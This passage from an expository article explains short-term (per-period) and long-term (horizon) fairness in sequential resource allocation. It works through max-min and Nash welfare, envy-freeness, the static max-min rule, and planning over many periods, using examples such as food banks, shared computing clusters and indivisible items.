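# Short-term and long-term fairness in sequential resource allocation

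## The allocation problem and two ways to measure fairness

Sequential resource allocation divides a limited resource among several claimants over a series of rounds, with each round's division final before the next begins. Examples include a food bank truck that serves one stop after another and a university computing cluster whose research groups need many processors in some weeks and few in others. Whether the division is fair depends partly on the period over which it is measured, because a claimant can fall far behind over a year in which every day's division looked fair, and divisions that look unequal on most days can even out over time.

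The subject belongs to fair division, the study of how to split goods among people with competing claims. It overlaps with operations research, which applies mathematics to logistics and scheduling, and with mechanism design, which is about designing rules that still work when participants pursue their own interests.

### The model

There are n agents, who may be households, departments or computer users. Time runs in periods, numbered 1 to T, and the whole run of T periods is the horizon. In period t each agent i reveals a demand d(i,t), the most it can use in that period. The allocator, who may have a forecast of later demands or none at all, then gives agent i an amount a(i,t) and cannot take it back afterwards. The agent's utility for the period is

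u(i,t) = min( a(i,t), d(i,t) ),

so each unit up to the demand is worth one and any unit beyond it is worth nothing. A user who needs four processors today gets no more out of ten than out of four. Timing counts too. Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework*, assume that an agent values an allocation only in the period in which it asks for it. Definitions of fairness usually take the reported demands as true and leave lying to a separate analysis of incentives.

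An agent's result over the horizon is the sum of its utilities in the separate periods. This assumes that it is sensible to add up benefits from different periods, an assumption that *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare* (Lodi, Olivier and colleagues, 2021) states explicitly. The assumption seems reasonable for processor time on a long computation. It is much less reasonable for food, since a family that got nothing this week does not recover the missed meals from a double box next week. Any conclusion about fairness over the horizon depends on how well adding utilities fits the case.

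The supply comes in two main forms. One is renewed capacity, which arrives each period and is lost if nobody uses it. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) models a shared computing system this way. Each agent i contributes a fixed endowment of e(i) units per period, and the allocations in a period cannot add up to more than the total endowment, E. Idle processor time on Monday cannot be saved for Thursday, so any extra units an agent receives on Thursday to catch up must come from what the others would have received that day.

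A single stock is a fixed quantity B that has to last the whole horizon. *Sequential Fair Allocation* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard case, based on a food bank in New York State. A truck leaves with B units of food and visits T sites. At each site the operator counts the people who have come and decides how much each of them gets, without knowing how many are waiting at later sites. Food held back at one stop is still available at the next, so the operator risks either running out early or coming home with food on the truck. Each person appears at only one stop, so fairness over the horizon compares people at early stops with people at late ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues let the same agent come back several times, which brings the single stock closer to the computing case.

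Some supplies fall in between. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (2025) studies a stockpile that random donations replenish each period but whose storage space is limited, so the allocator may run out of supplies or have to throw some away.

### What counts as a fair division

In a single period, max-min fairness makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. According to *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021), it is the default rule in most operating systems and most hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one computer. When endowments differ, Zahedi and Freeman divide each agent's utility by its endowment before comparing agents, so an agent that contributes twice as much can expect twice as much back.

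The procedure for finding the max-min division is called water-filling. Suppose there are 10 units and three agents who want 2, 5 and 8. An equal split would give each agent 3⅓, but the first wants only 2, so it gets 2. The other two split the remaining 8 units equally, and since both want at least 4, the procedure stops with an allocation of 2, 4 and 4. This is like pouring 10 units of water into three tanks of heights 2, 5 and 8, joined at the bottom. The water stands at the same level in every tank that is not yet full. Each agent receives its demand or the final water level, here 4, whichever is smaller.

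A division is Pareto efficient if no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. When utilities are capped at demand, this means that if any agent gets less than it asked for, every unit must go to an agent who can use it. Zahedi and Freeman use this condition as their definition. The divisions 2, 4, 4 and 0, 2, 8 both satisfy it, so efficiency alone does not make a division fair.

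Nash welfare is the product of the agents' utilities. For 2, 4, 4 it is 32; for 2, 5, 3 it is 30; and for any division that leaves someone with nothing it is zero. Maximizing it strikes a compromise between a large total and an equal division. It is one member of a family of objectives known as α-fairness, which Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, write as a sum over agents,

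F(u) = Σ f(uᵢ), where f(u) = (u^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and f(u) = log u if α = 1.

The number α sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the formula ranks divisions by total utility alone. At α = 1, it is the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, so maximizing it also maximizes Nash welfare. As α goes to infinity, the best division approaches the max-min one.

In the water-filling example, every positive α gives 2, 4, 4 because all three agents turn a unit of resource into a unit of utility. The criteria can give different allocations when agents benefit at different rates. Suppose two agents share one unit of resource, and the first gets 2 units of utility from each unit of resource while the second gets 1. Maximizing total utility gives everything to the first agent. Nash welfare splits the resource in half, for utilities of 1 and ½. Max-min fairness gives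 the first agent a third of the resource, and both end up with a utility of ⅔. In general, the first agent's utility is 2^(1/α) times the second's, so the ratio is 4 at α = ½, 2 at α = 1, and about 1.4 at α = 2, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

Unlike all of these, envy compares bundles from one agent's point of view at a time. An agent's envy is the amount by which it would be better off with someone else's allocation. In the division 2, 4, 4, the first agent has less than the others but envies neither, because it has no use for more than 2. When the resource is divisible, all demands are known and utilities are linear, a division that maximizes Nash welfare is both envy-free and Pareto efficient. Sinclair and colleagues take this result from the economist Hal Varian.

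When agents own endowments, one further standard is sharing incentives, which means that no agent should do worse in the pool than it would have done by keeping its endowment.

### Two objectives

The allocation now repeats every period. Let u_t be the list of all agents' utilities in period t, and let F be a fairness measure such as α-fairness. F can be applied in two places.

| | Per-period fairness | Horizon fairness |
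|---|---|---|
| Objective | (1/T) Σ F(u_t) | F( (1/T) Σ u_t ) |
| Order of steps | score each period, then average the scores | average each agent's utility, then score the averages |

The formulas differ only in the order of the two steps, but that difference can reverse how they rank two schedules. Suppose two agents share a machine that yields 4 units of useful work per period when one of them has priority, but only 3 when they split it evenly, because switching between their jobs takes time. An even split gives each agent 1.5 units per period. If they take turns having priority, they get 3 and 1 in the first period and 1 and 3 in the second. Let F be the utility of the worse-off agent. Applying F in each period and then averaging gives 1.5 for the even split and 1 for taking turns. Averaging each agent's utility over the two periods and then applying F gives 1.5 for the even split and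 2 for taking turns.

This follows from the shape of F. Any measure that is averse to inequality gives more weight to an extra unit for someone who has little. If F is applied before averaging, "has little" means little in this period, so a bad period lowers the score even when the next one makes up for it. If F is applied after averaging, only the running total matters, so an imbalance that reverses itself does not lower the score, but one that builds up lowers it a great deal. For the same schedule, the average of the F scores cannot exceed the F score of the averages (Jensen's inequality for concave functions). At α = 0, where F is just a sum, the order makes no difference. The two kinds of fairness therefore disagree only when F is averse to inequality, and the disagreement can be very large.

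If utilities add up across periods, a sequence of allocations that is free of envy in every period is also free of envy over the whole horizon. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) shows this for cases where the same items, such as household chores, are allocated repeatedly. The same reasoning applies when demands change from period to period. However, an agent that wanted nothing in the early periods cannot envy what the others received then, so totals can be very unequal even when there is no envy.

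An allocation that is efficient in every round may still be inefficient overall. In an example from Igarashi and colleagues, one agent values two items at 4 and 5, and the other values them at 3 and 9. The first agent takes both items in two rounds and the second takes both in the next two, for totals of 18 and 24. No single round can be changed to help one agent without hurting the other. But both agents would do better, with totals of 21 and 27, if the first agent took the first item in all four rounds and the second item in only one. This can happen only when agents differ in how they value different items. If there is one resource, renewed each period and worth the same to every agent up to its demand, dividing it efficiently in each period produces the largest possible total over the horizon, and efficient allocations differ only in how they share that total among the agents.

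### The hindsight allocation

An allocator who learns demands one period at a time is usually judged against the hindsight allocation, the fair division the allocator would have chosen had all demands been known at the start.

If N people turn up across all the food truck's sites, the hindsight share is B/N each. But the operator does not know N at the first site, and Sinclair and colleagues use a case with only two sites to prove that no rule can guarantee everyone exactly this share. Suppose the truck carries 60 units, two people are waiting at the first site, and either one or two will be waiting at the second. The hindsight share is 20 units if one person is waiting at the second site and 15 if two are. If the operator hands out 20 each at the first site and two more people appear, those two get 10 each. If the operator hands out 15 each and only one more person appears, that person either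 gets the remaining 30 units, twice what the others got, or takes 15 and leaves 15 unused.

When agents return, Hassanzadeh and colleagues add up each agent's demands over the horizon and apply water-filling to the totals. If the demands of 2, 5 and 8 above were totals for a month and the stock were 10, the hindsight totals would again be 2, 4 and 4, regardless of the order of the requests. No rule that lacks knowledge of the future can achieve higher Nash welfare, so this allocation serves as both a target and an upper bound.

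Renewed capacity is more restrictive, because even an allocator with perfect foresight cannot move a processor-hour from one day to another. An agent that needs nothing until the last period can receive at most one period's capacity, however large its demand and however much the others have already received. The hindsight allocation for renewed capacity therefore depends on when demands occur as well as how large they are. Si Salem and colleagues use a less demanding benchmark, the best single allocation held fixed through all the periods, and call the shortfall from it fairness regret.

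### Where the distinction comes from

Si Salem and colleagues call the two objectives slot-fairness and horizon-fairness. These names are recent, and *Fair Resource Allocation in Virtualized O-RAN Platforms* (2024) has since adopted them for mobile networks. The distinction is older. Si Salem and colleagues credit both earlier work on wireless networks and Lodi and colleagues, who separate "single-period" from "T-period" fair allocation. Igarashi and colleagues write "per-round" and "overall". *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) draws a different distinction, using short-term fairness for the disparity in each outcome that actually occurs and long-term fairness for the disparity in expected outcomes.

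Networking researchers were measuring the gap between short-term and long-term fairness around 2000. In *An Analysis of Short-Term Fairness in Wireless Media Access Protocols*, Koksal, Kassab and Balakrishnan studied stations competing for one radio channel. If stations A and B transmit in the order ABABABAB, the channel is fair over almost any stretch. If the order is AAAABBBB, it is fair over all eight transmissions but badly unfair over the first four, which all go to A. In their recordings of two real stations, each had the channel about half the time in the long run, but the shares became acceptably even only over stretches of roughly 950 transmissions or more.

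They also stated that short-term fairness implies long-term fairness, because a long run is many short runs put together. This holds under their model's assumption that every competing station always has something to send, but it fails when demand is intermittent.

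## Why equal treatment in each period can leave unequal totals

When agents need a resource at different times, dividing it fairly in each period can still leave them with very unequal totals. This can happen with just three agents and three periods under the static max-min rule, which applies max-min fairness in each period without considering earlier allocations. Operating systems use max-min fairness, as do the schedulers of Hadoop and Spark, which process large data sets on clusters of machines (Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, *Dynamic Proportional Sharing*, 2018).

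### Equal demands, unequal totals

In an example from Zahedi and Freeman, three agents each contribute 1 unit of capacity per period, so the pool holds 3 units. The first two agents want 2 units in every period. The third agent wants nothing in the first two periods and 6 units in the third period, so each agent asks for 6 units in total. The table shows how much of its request each agent receives.

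| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.5 of 2 | 1.5 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Agent 2 | 1.5 of 2 | 1.5 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Agent 3 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

In periods 1 and 2, the third agent has no use for its unit, so the other two split the pool and get 1.5 units each in each period. In period 3, all three agents want more than 1 unit, and each gets 1.

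No single period looks wrong, because the agents use the whole pool every time and those who want more than they get all receive the same amount. The third agent doesn't envy the others, because if it had received their 1.5, 1.5 and 1, it could have used only the last unit.

Using only their own endowments, the agents would have obtained 3, 3 and 1 units of useful capacity, or 7 in all. Pooling yields 9. The other two agents keep the entire gain, though it comes from the 2 units that the third agent didn't need in the first two periods.

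Giving the third agent the whole pool in period 3 would have made the totals equal, at 3, 3 and 3, with nothing wasted. That is the hindsight allocation for this example, and a later section describes a credit rule that reaches it.

### Crowded periods and quiet ones

Only the third agent's demand is uneven, but unevenness does no harm by itself. In each row below, every agent still asks for 6 units in total, and only the timing changes.

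| Demands of the three agents | Totals under the static max-min rule |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 for two agents; 0, 0, 6 for the third | 4, 4, 1 |
| 2, 2, 2 for every agent | 3, 3, 3 |
| 6, 0, 0 for the first; 0, 6, 0 for the second; 0, 0, 6 for the third | 3, 3, 3 |
| 0, 0, 6 for every agent | 1, 1, 1 |

When the three peaks fall in different periods, each agent has the pool to itself once and takes 3 units. These totals match those for constant demand, even though each agent's demand is very uneven. When all the peaks coincide, the totals are again equal but low, because nobody uses the pool in the first two periods. The totals are unequal when one agent needs the resource at a crowded time and the others can also draw on it at quieter times.

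A formula makes the mechanism clearer. With equal endowments, agent i's total under the static max-min rule is

Σₜ min( d(i,t), L(t) ),

where L(t) is the final water level in period t. In the first row of the table the levels are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. An agent that asks for something in every period can collect up to the water level every time. An agent that asks only once collects it only once, so it keeps pace only if the level in that one period is high, and that happens when the others want little.

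The formula also implies that the order of the periods does not affect the totals. If the third agent's demand for 6 came first, the totals would still be 4, 4 and 1. But the order does affect how an allocator can correct the imbalance. If this demand comes last, the allocator can see that the third agent has received nothing so far. If it comes first, there is no history, and by the time the other agents have received more, the third agent has no use for compensation. Only an allocator that foresaw the later demands could have given it more.

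### How large the gap can become

In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) state the general result that, among n users with the same average demand, the worst-case ratio between two users' totals under the static max-min rule grows at least in proportion to n. Zahedi and Freeman based their three-agent example on the proof of this result, and the example extends easily to any n.

Suppose n agents each contribute 1 unit per period for n periods. All but one want 2 units in every period. The last agent wants nothing until period n, when it wants 2n, so every agent's total demand is 2n. In each of the first n − 1 periods, the other n − 1 agents split the n units equally. Each gets n/(n − 1) per period, which adds up to n by the end of period n − 1. In period n, every agent gets 1 unit. The last agent therefore finishes with 1 unit, and the others finish with n + 1 each. With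 100 agents, the totals are 1 and 101. Giving the last agent all 100 units in the final period would have left every agent with 100.

The number of agents, n, also limits how far the totals of two agents with equal total demand can differ, provided no agent ever asks for more than the whole pool. If endowments are again 1, an agent that asks for d units, where d is at most n, receives at least the smaller of d and 1. Both are at least d/n, so over the horizon every agent receives at least 1/n of its total demand. No agent receives more than its total demand, so the two totals can differ by at most a factor of n.

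Some demands reach this ceiling exactly. Suppose n − 1 agents each want 1 unit in every one of n periods, while the last agent wants n units in the final period only. Each of the steady agents receives n units in total, and the last agent receives 1. The last agent's unit sat idle in all the earlier periods, so nobody gained from its absence. Its only argument for catching up is that the totals are unequal, whereas the third agent in the 4, 4, 1 example can also argue that the others used its capacity.

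If agents may ask for more than the pool holds, the gap can also grow with the number of periods. Suppose the pool holds 2 units in each of T periods. One agent wants 2 units every period, and the other wants 2T units in the last period. Their totals are 2T − 1 and 1, so after ten periods the first agent has 19 times as much. Very little of this gap is due to the rule, because no allocation could have given the second agent more than 2 units. Equal total demand is therefore only a rough guide to what agents could fairly expect, and a poor one when much of the demand is impossible to meet.

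Less extreme demand patterns produce smaller gaps between users' totals. In an example from Vuppalapati and colleagues, three users share 6 units in each of five periods, and each wants 10 units in total. One user wants 1 unit in the first period, none in the next two, and the other 9 in the last two, when demand exceeds the pool. That user gets 5 units, while the best-served user gets all 10.

Real demand varies enough for such patterns to be plausible. Vuppalapati and colleagues examined usage records from Google's clusters over 30 days and from Snowflake, a cloud database service, over 14 days. For 40 to 70 percent of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average. Because this variation leads to unequal totals only when users' peaks overlap, they also replayed part of the Snowflake record on a working system. They picked 100 users and a 15-minute window at random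 and reallocated the available memory every second. Under the static max-min rule, the best-off user received four times as much memory relative to demand as the worst-off.

A factor of four is far below the worst case of a hundred for 100 users, but it is a large difference between customers of the same service. The experiment covers only 15 minutes, so it doesn't show whether such gaps close or widen over weeks. The gap was larger when every user had a fixed equal share of the memory. The fastest user's throughput was then 7.8 times the slowest user's, compared with 4.3 times under the static max-min rule. Fixed shares disadvantage users with bursts of demand, who can't borrow memory that others leave idle.

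### Indivisible items

Totals can also grow unequal when preferences stay the same, if the items can't be split. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) imagine Alice and Bob repeatedly sharing a cake and a donut, one item each. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the donut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5.

Alice and Bob like the donut equally, but Bob likes the cake slightly more than Alice does. If Alice gets the donut and Bob gets the cake, her utility is 0.5 and his is 0.3. If they swap, hers is 0.2 and his is 0.5. Max-min fairness gives Alice the donut because the worse-off person then has 0.3 instead of 0.2. Nothing changes between rounds, so Bob never gets the donut. After ten rounds, Alice has a total utility of 5 and Bob has 3.

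Rotating the donut can equalize the totals. If Alice gets it in x of the ten rounds, her total is 2 + 0.3x and Bob's is 5 − 0.2x. Both totals are 3.8 when x = 6. Giving Bob the donut in the other four rounds lowers the combined utility of each from 0.8 to 0.7, so the combined total falls from 8 to 7.6.

Equal totals can still leave envy. Under the 6:4 rotation, Bob would prefer Alice's six donuts and four cakes, which are worth 4.2 to him. A 5:5 rotation ends the envy because both people receive the same items, but the totals become 3.5 for Alice and 4 for Bob. Igarashi and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of agents, passing the bundles around in a circle leaves nobody envious at the end.

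Whether fairness over the horizon lowers total utility depends on the case. Si Salem and colleagues argue that it sacrifices less total utility than fairness in every period. The shared machine in the previous section, which does more work when the agents take turns, fits their argument. Moving from 4, 4, 1 to 3, 3, 3 leaves the total at 9. The cake and donut example is a counterexample, because the max-min choice in each round also has the highest total.

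When items are indivisible, exact fairness within a period is often impossible, as when two people want the same single item. A common substitute is envy-freeness up to one good, which allows an agent to envy another as long as removing some single item from the other's bundle would eliminate the envy. Unlike exact envy-freeness, this weaker standard can be met in every round and still fail for the combined allocation. Suppose one item arrives each day for ten days, Alice and Bob value it equally, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Each day's allocation meets the standard, because removing Alice's one item would eliminate Bob's envy. But the tie-breaking rule favors Alice every day, so after ten days she has ten items and Bob has none, and he would still envy her if one were removed.

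An allocation can also be equal overall but unfair on each day, as when Alice gets both of Monday's items and Bob gets both of Tuesday's. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) study whether an allocator can be fair in both ways when it knows all the items and everyone's values in advance. They prove that with two agents, some allocation is always envy-free up to one good both on each day and overall. The same is true for any number of agents who all rank the items in the same order. With more than two agents whose rankings differ, the daily guarantee still holds, but the overall guarantee they prove is weaker. Each of the n agents would reach its proportional share, 1/n of the value it places on all the items, if it received one more item. An allocator with full information can therefore avoid the kind of drift that gave Alice all ten items while remaining fair on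 each day.

### When extra periods add nothing

Lodi and colleagues give the conditions under which there is nothing to gain from looking beyond a single period. Let X be the set of possible allocations, which is the same in every period. Let τ(x) be the list of benefits agents get from allocation x, and let φ be a measure of unfairness that treats the agents alike and is zero exactly when all benefits are equal. The one-period problem is to choose x from X to minimize φ(τ(x)). The T-period problem is to choose x(1), …, x(T) from X to minimize φ of the agents' average benefits over the T periods.

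They prove that if X is convex and τ is linear, both problems have the same minimum. X is convex if any average of possible allocations is also possible, as when a resource can be split into any fractions. τ is linear if averaging allocations averages their benefits in the same way.

The proof takes the best schedule for T periods and averages it:

x̄ = (1/T) Σₜ x(t).

Because X is convex, x̄ is a possible allocation for a single period. Because τ is linear,

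τ(x̄) = (1/T) Σₜ τ(x(t)),

so x̄ gives every agent in one period exactly the average benefit that it had under the schedule. One period can therefore be as fair as T periods. It can't be fairer, because an allocator with T periods could simply repeat the best one-period allocation. The argument still holds if the allocator must also keep the total benefit above some minimum in each period, since averaging preserves that condition too.

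In an example from the same paper, exactly one of two agents gets a single indivisible unit in each period, so no single period can be equal. The unit is worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second. Over three periods, giving it to the first agent once and to the second twice produces a total of 2 for each, an average of ⅔ per period. If the unit could be split, giving a third of it to the first agent and two thirds to the second would provide both with ⅔ in every period. Rotation is therefore a substitute for splitting the unit. Taking turns helps with the shared machine for a similar reason. Mixing the two priority schedules half and half without loss would give each agent 2 units per period, but switching between jobs makes that impossible.

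The theorem does not guarantee equality. Lodi and colleagues also consider three agents who share one divisible unit, where the first agent gains three quarters of whatever goes to the other two. Ambulances can work similarly, since an ambulance stationed in one district also helps neighboring districts somewhat. The three agents could benefit equally only if the first received a negative allocation, so perfect equality is impossible in a single period and, by the theorem, over any number of periods.

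The theorem also fails when demand changes, because the benefit of an allocation then depends on the date. In the opening example, the schedule with totals of 3, 3 and 3 allocates 1.5, 1.5, 0 in each of the first two periods and 0, 0, 3 in the last, which averages to 1, 1, 1 per period. But allocating 1, 1, 1 in every period gives useful totals of 3, 3 and 1, because the third agent needs capacity only in the last period and can't use the units it receives in the first two.

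The cap on useful units also makes benefits nonlinear, but it is harmless if demands stay constant. Averaging allocations across periods then leaves every agent at least as well off, because it can only reduce the number of units above the cap. Repeating the max-min allocation is therefore also max-min fair over the horizon. This fits Vuppalapati and colleagues' observation that the classical guarantees of max-min fairness assume constant demand. Past allocations can also change benefits. In *Repeatedly Matching Items to Agents Fairly and Efficiently* (2022), an item's value to an agent depends on how often that agent has already used it, so a matching that is fair once may stop being fair when repeated.

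Other research studies allocations that change the population making later claims. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) simulates a college that admits applicants from two groups with the same innate ability, one of which faces a social bias that lowers its chance of success. Each year's admissions affect the next year's bias. Admitting more of the disadvantaged group may create role models, but admitting applicants who then fail may reinforce a stereotype. In the simulations, a college that tries to maximize the number of successful students chooses fairer policies as it gives more weight to the future. Those policies appear to reduce student success somewhat over a short horizon, but over a long one fairness and success rise together. In the 4, 4, 1 example, by contrast, the demands would have been the same under any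 rule.

### The case for a rule without memory

Freeman and colleagues prove that the static max-min rule is efficient and strategyproof and satisfies sharing incentives, provided agents get no value from units beyond their demand. Efficiency follows from the definition, since the rule either meets every demand or gives the whole pool to agents who can use it.

The proof of strategyproofness treats each period separately. If an honest agent gets everything it wants, a false report can't improve on that. If it gets less than it wants, it is at the water level, and no other agent has more per unit of endowment. Asking for more doesn't raise the level, and asking for less can only reduce the agent's share. Because the rule doesn't depend on past periods, a report also has no effect on later ones. This last step fails for a rule that does depend on past periods, since an agent may then accept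 less in one period to improve its position in a later one.

Sharing incentives follow from strategyproofness. An agent could always report a demand equal to its endowment and receive that amount. Since an honest report does at least as well as any other, an honest agent gets at least as much use from the pool as it would from its own endowment. This guarantee holds in every period as well as over the whole horizon, which matters to agents with deadlines, such as a research group counting on its own processors on a particular day. The division that gives 3, 3 and 3 fails the per-period guarantee because the first two agents receive nothing in period 3, although each owns 1 unit and wants 2.

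These properties depend on the assumption that surplus units have no value. But a spare processor might be slightly useful, for example for running duplicates of tasks in case one fails. Suppose two agents own one processor each, and the first urgently needs two while the second has only this minor use for its own. The static max-min rule gives both processors to the first agent. The second would have done better by staying out of the pool or by claiming an urgent need for one. Freeman and colleagues prove that when surplus units have any value, no efficient rule can be strategyproof or guarantee agents even a fixed fraction of what they would get alone.

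Under the original assumption, Zahedi and Freeman know of no other rule that has all three properties. But sharing incentives guarantee only that no agent does worse by joining the pool. They don't determine who should get the gains from pooling. The third agent in the opening example gets 1 unit with or without the pool, so the guarantee holds even though that agent has no reason to join.

Those gains can be very uneven. Zahedi and Freeman simulated 50 agents over 500 periods of 15 minutes, using demand records from a Google cluster and setting each agent's endowment to its average demand. Under the static max-min rule, no agent did worse than it would have done alone, but relative to endowment, the worst-off agent received on average only 0.08 times as much as the best-off. Under a rule that equalizes running totals, the ratio was 0.40. The ranking reversed when they compared each agent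 with what it would have obtained alone. The static max-min rule was then the most even of the four rules they tested, but its ratio of worst to best was only 0.018. Since the worst-off agent roughly broke even, some agents must have received dozens of times what they would have obtained alone.

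## Planning a fair schedule when the future is known

The most direct way to prevent unequal totals is to choose the allocations for all T periods at once. This requires knowing in advance how much each possible allocation will benefit each agent. Ambulance services come fairly close to knowing this, because driving times from a base to the surrounding streets are roughly predictable. Planners can therefore work out which districts any placement of vehicles would serve.

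### The T-period problem

Lodi and colleagues treat this as the T-period problem of the previous section, with a limit on inefficiency added. In the same notation, where τ(x) lists the agents' benefits and φ measures unfairness, the planner chooses the allocations x(1), …, x(T) to

minimize φ( (1/T) Σₜ τ(x(t)) ), subject to η(x(t)) ≤ η̄ in every period t.

The function η measures inefficiency. It compares the agents' total benefit in one period with the largest and smallest totals that any allocation could produce:

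η(x) = (largest total − total under x) / (largest total − smallest total).

It is 0 for the most productive allocation and 1 for the least productive. The planner sets the limit η̄. Without this limit, giving nothing to anyone would count as perfectly fair, since all benefits would be zero. The limit applies to each period separately, so a productive period can't make up for a wasteful one.

A strict limit on inefficiency can rule out equality. In the earlier case of an indivisible unit worth 2 to one agent and 1 to another, rotation gives both a total of 2 after three periods. If the planner may also leave the unit unused, the largest combined benefit in a period is 2 and the smallest is 0, so giving the unit to the second agent has an inefficiency of ½. Rotation is therefore allowed if η̄ is at least ½. Under any stricter limit, the first agent must get the unit every time. Equality also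 reduces the two agents' combined benefit over three periods from a possible 6 to 4.

### How long equality takes

Suppose that a identical units arrive in each period, that none of them can be split, and that each is worth τᵢ to agent i, where every τᵢ is a positive whole number. Lodi and colleagues prove that the shortest horizon over which all agents can receive the same total, other than zero, is

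T̄ = ⌈ (1/a) Σᵢ L/τᵢ ⌉,

where L is the least common multiple of the τᵢ and the brackets mean rounding up.

Agent i's total is always a multiple of τᵢ, so if all the agents have equal totals, that total must be a multiple of every τᵢ. The smallest such positive number is L. To reach it, agent i needs L/τᵢ units, and the allocator can hand out only a units per period. Suppose it hands out one unit per period. With values of 2 and 1, L is 2, the agents need 1 + 2 = 3 units, and equality takes three periods. With values of 5, 3 and 2, L is 30 and equality takes 6 + 10 + 15 = 31 periods.

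For this schedule to work, the efficiency limit must be loose enough to allow a period in which every unit goes to the agent who values it least, and a last period in which there may be only one unit left. Lodi and colleagues show that any η̄ below 1 is high enough if it is at least 1 − min(τₘᵢₙ/τₘₐₓ, 1/a), where τₘᵢₙ and τₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest values. For values of 2 and 1, this threshold is the ½ found above. For η̄ below the threshold, they construct cases in which equality within T̄ periods is impossible.

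The formula is very sensitive to the exact values. If the unit were worth 2.01 to the first agent instead of 2, the values scaled to whole numbers would be 201 and 100, and exact equality would take 301 periods. Yet the three-period plan would give totals of 2.01 and 2, which few people would call unfair.

Equality can come much sooner if the resource is divisible and the only restriction is on how many agents can share it at once. For example, a government might divide its budget freely but fund at most r of n projects a year, because spreading the money further would leave every project with too little. If the efficiency limit is again loose enough, perfect equality takes n/r years, rounded up, so seven projects funded at most three at a time would need three years.

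A longer fair plan can give everyone more per period than the shortest one. In another example from the paper, four agents form two pairs, and a unit given to either member of a pair is worth 1 to both. Three units are available per period. The planner can achieve equality in one period by giving each pair one unit and leaving the third unused, so everyone gets 1. Over two periods, the planner can give all three units to one pair and then all three to the other, so everyone gets 3, or 1.5 per period. A planner who cares only about unfairness has no reason to prefer the longer plan, since φ is zero for both.

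### When exact equality comes too late

More complicated sets of allocations have no such formula, and some have no perfectly fair plan of any length. In these cases, Lodi and colleagues first find the lowest unfairness achievable over any number of periods, and then the fewest periods needed to achieve it.

That number can be impractically large even in a simple case. Suppose that each period one of two agents receives an indivisible unit, and the other also gets some benefit from it. The first agent gets a benefit of 1 from each unit it receives and 15/37 from each unit the second receives. The second gets 1 from each of its own units and 15/47 from each of the first agent's. Their totals are exactly equal only if the first agent receives 517 units for every 592 that the second receives. These numbers have no common factor, so perfect equality takes at least 1,109 periods, or just over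 three years if a period is a day.

However, a ratio of 517 to 592 is very close to 7 to 8. Over 15 periods, giving the first agent seven units and the second eight puts their totals within 0.1 percent of each other. With only five periods, the best split is two to three, and the gap is about 13 percent.

More periods do not always narrow the gap. Two periods with one unit each leave a gap of about 6.5 percent, half the gap left by the best five-period plan. An even number of periods suits these agents because the ideal split is nearly even.

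Lodi, Sankaranarayanan and Wang (2022) give a general bound on the wait in *A Framework for Fair Decision-making Over Time with Time-invariant Utilities*. They first let the planner use each allocation for any fraction of the time, which gives the lowest unfairness possible over an unlimited horizon. They then round these fractions so that each allocation is used for a whole number of periods. In a plan of T periods, rounding changes each fraction by at most 1/T. If unfairness changes by at most K times the largest change in any fraction, every horizon of at least K/ε periods has a plan within ε of this minimum.

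In the 1,109-period example, K is about 1.28 when unfairness is measured as the difference between the agents' average benefits. A planner can therefore reduce that difference to 0.01 over any horizon of 128 periods or more. This guarantee is cautious, since the 15-period plan already does much better. It lets a planner predict how long approximate fairness will take, even when exact fairness would take years.

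### Why the fairest next step can be the wrong one

It would be much easier to plan one period at a time, always choosing the allocation that makes the running totals as equal as possible. Lodi and colleagues show that this greedy approach can miss a perfectly fair plan that takes only two periods. In their example, one indivisible unit goes to one of three agents in each period, with benefits such as these:

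| Who gets the unit | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Benefit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Giving the unit to B and then to C leaves every agent with 1. But in the first period, giving it to B or C creates a gap of 1 between the best-off and worst-off agents, while giving it to A creates a gap of only 0.1, so the greedy planner chooses A. In the second period, choosing A again raises the gap to 0.2, while choosing B or C would raise it to 1, so the planner gives A the unit again. A ends with 0.2, and B and C end with 0.

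The greedy planner never changes course, however long the horizon. After ten periods, the totals are 1, 0 and 0, whereas alternating between B and C would have given everyone 5. Counting past unfairness doesn't help, because any sequence of choices that leads to equality starts with one that looks unfair.

An efficiency limit would have prevented this failure. Giving the unit to A produces the smallest total benefit of the three choices, so any limit below 1 rules it out, and the greedy planner then picks B and C in turn. But greedy planning can also fail when nothing is wasted. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) describes two university lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over the past four semesters and must now share three courses per semester. The fairest next step is to give all three to the lecturer who has taught less, which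 narrows the gap from 5 courses to 2.

Suppose the other lecturer will be unable to teach in the following semester. The lecturer who was behind must then teach all three courses again and ends up ahead, with 9.5 courses to 8.5. A planner who knows about the absence gives that lecturer only 2.5 courses in the first semester and gives the remaining half-course to the other lecturer. After the second semester, both have taught 9 courses.

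### Ambulances in Utrecht

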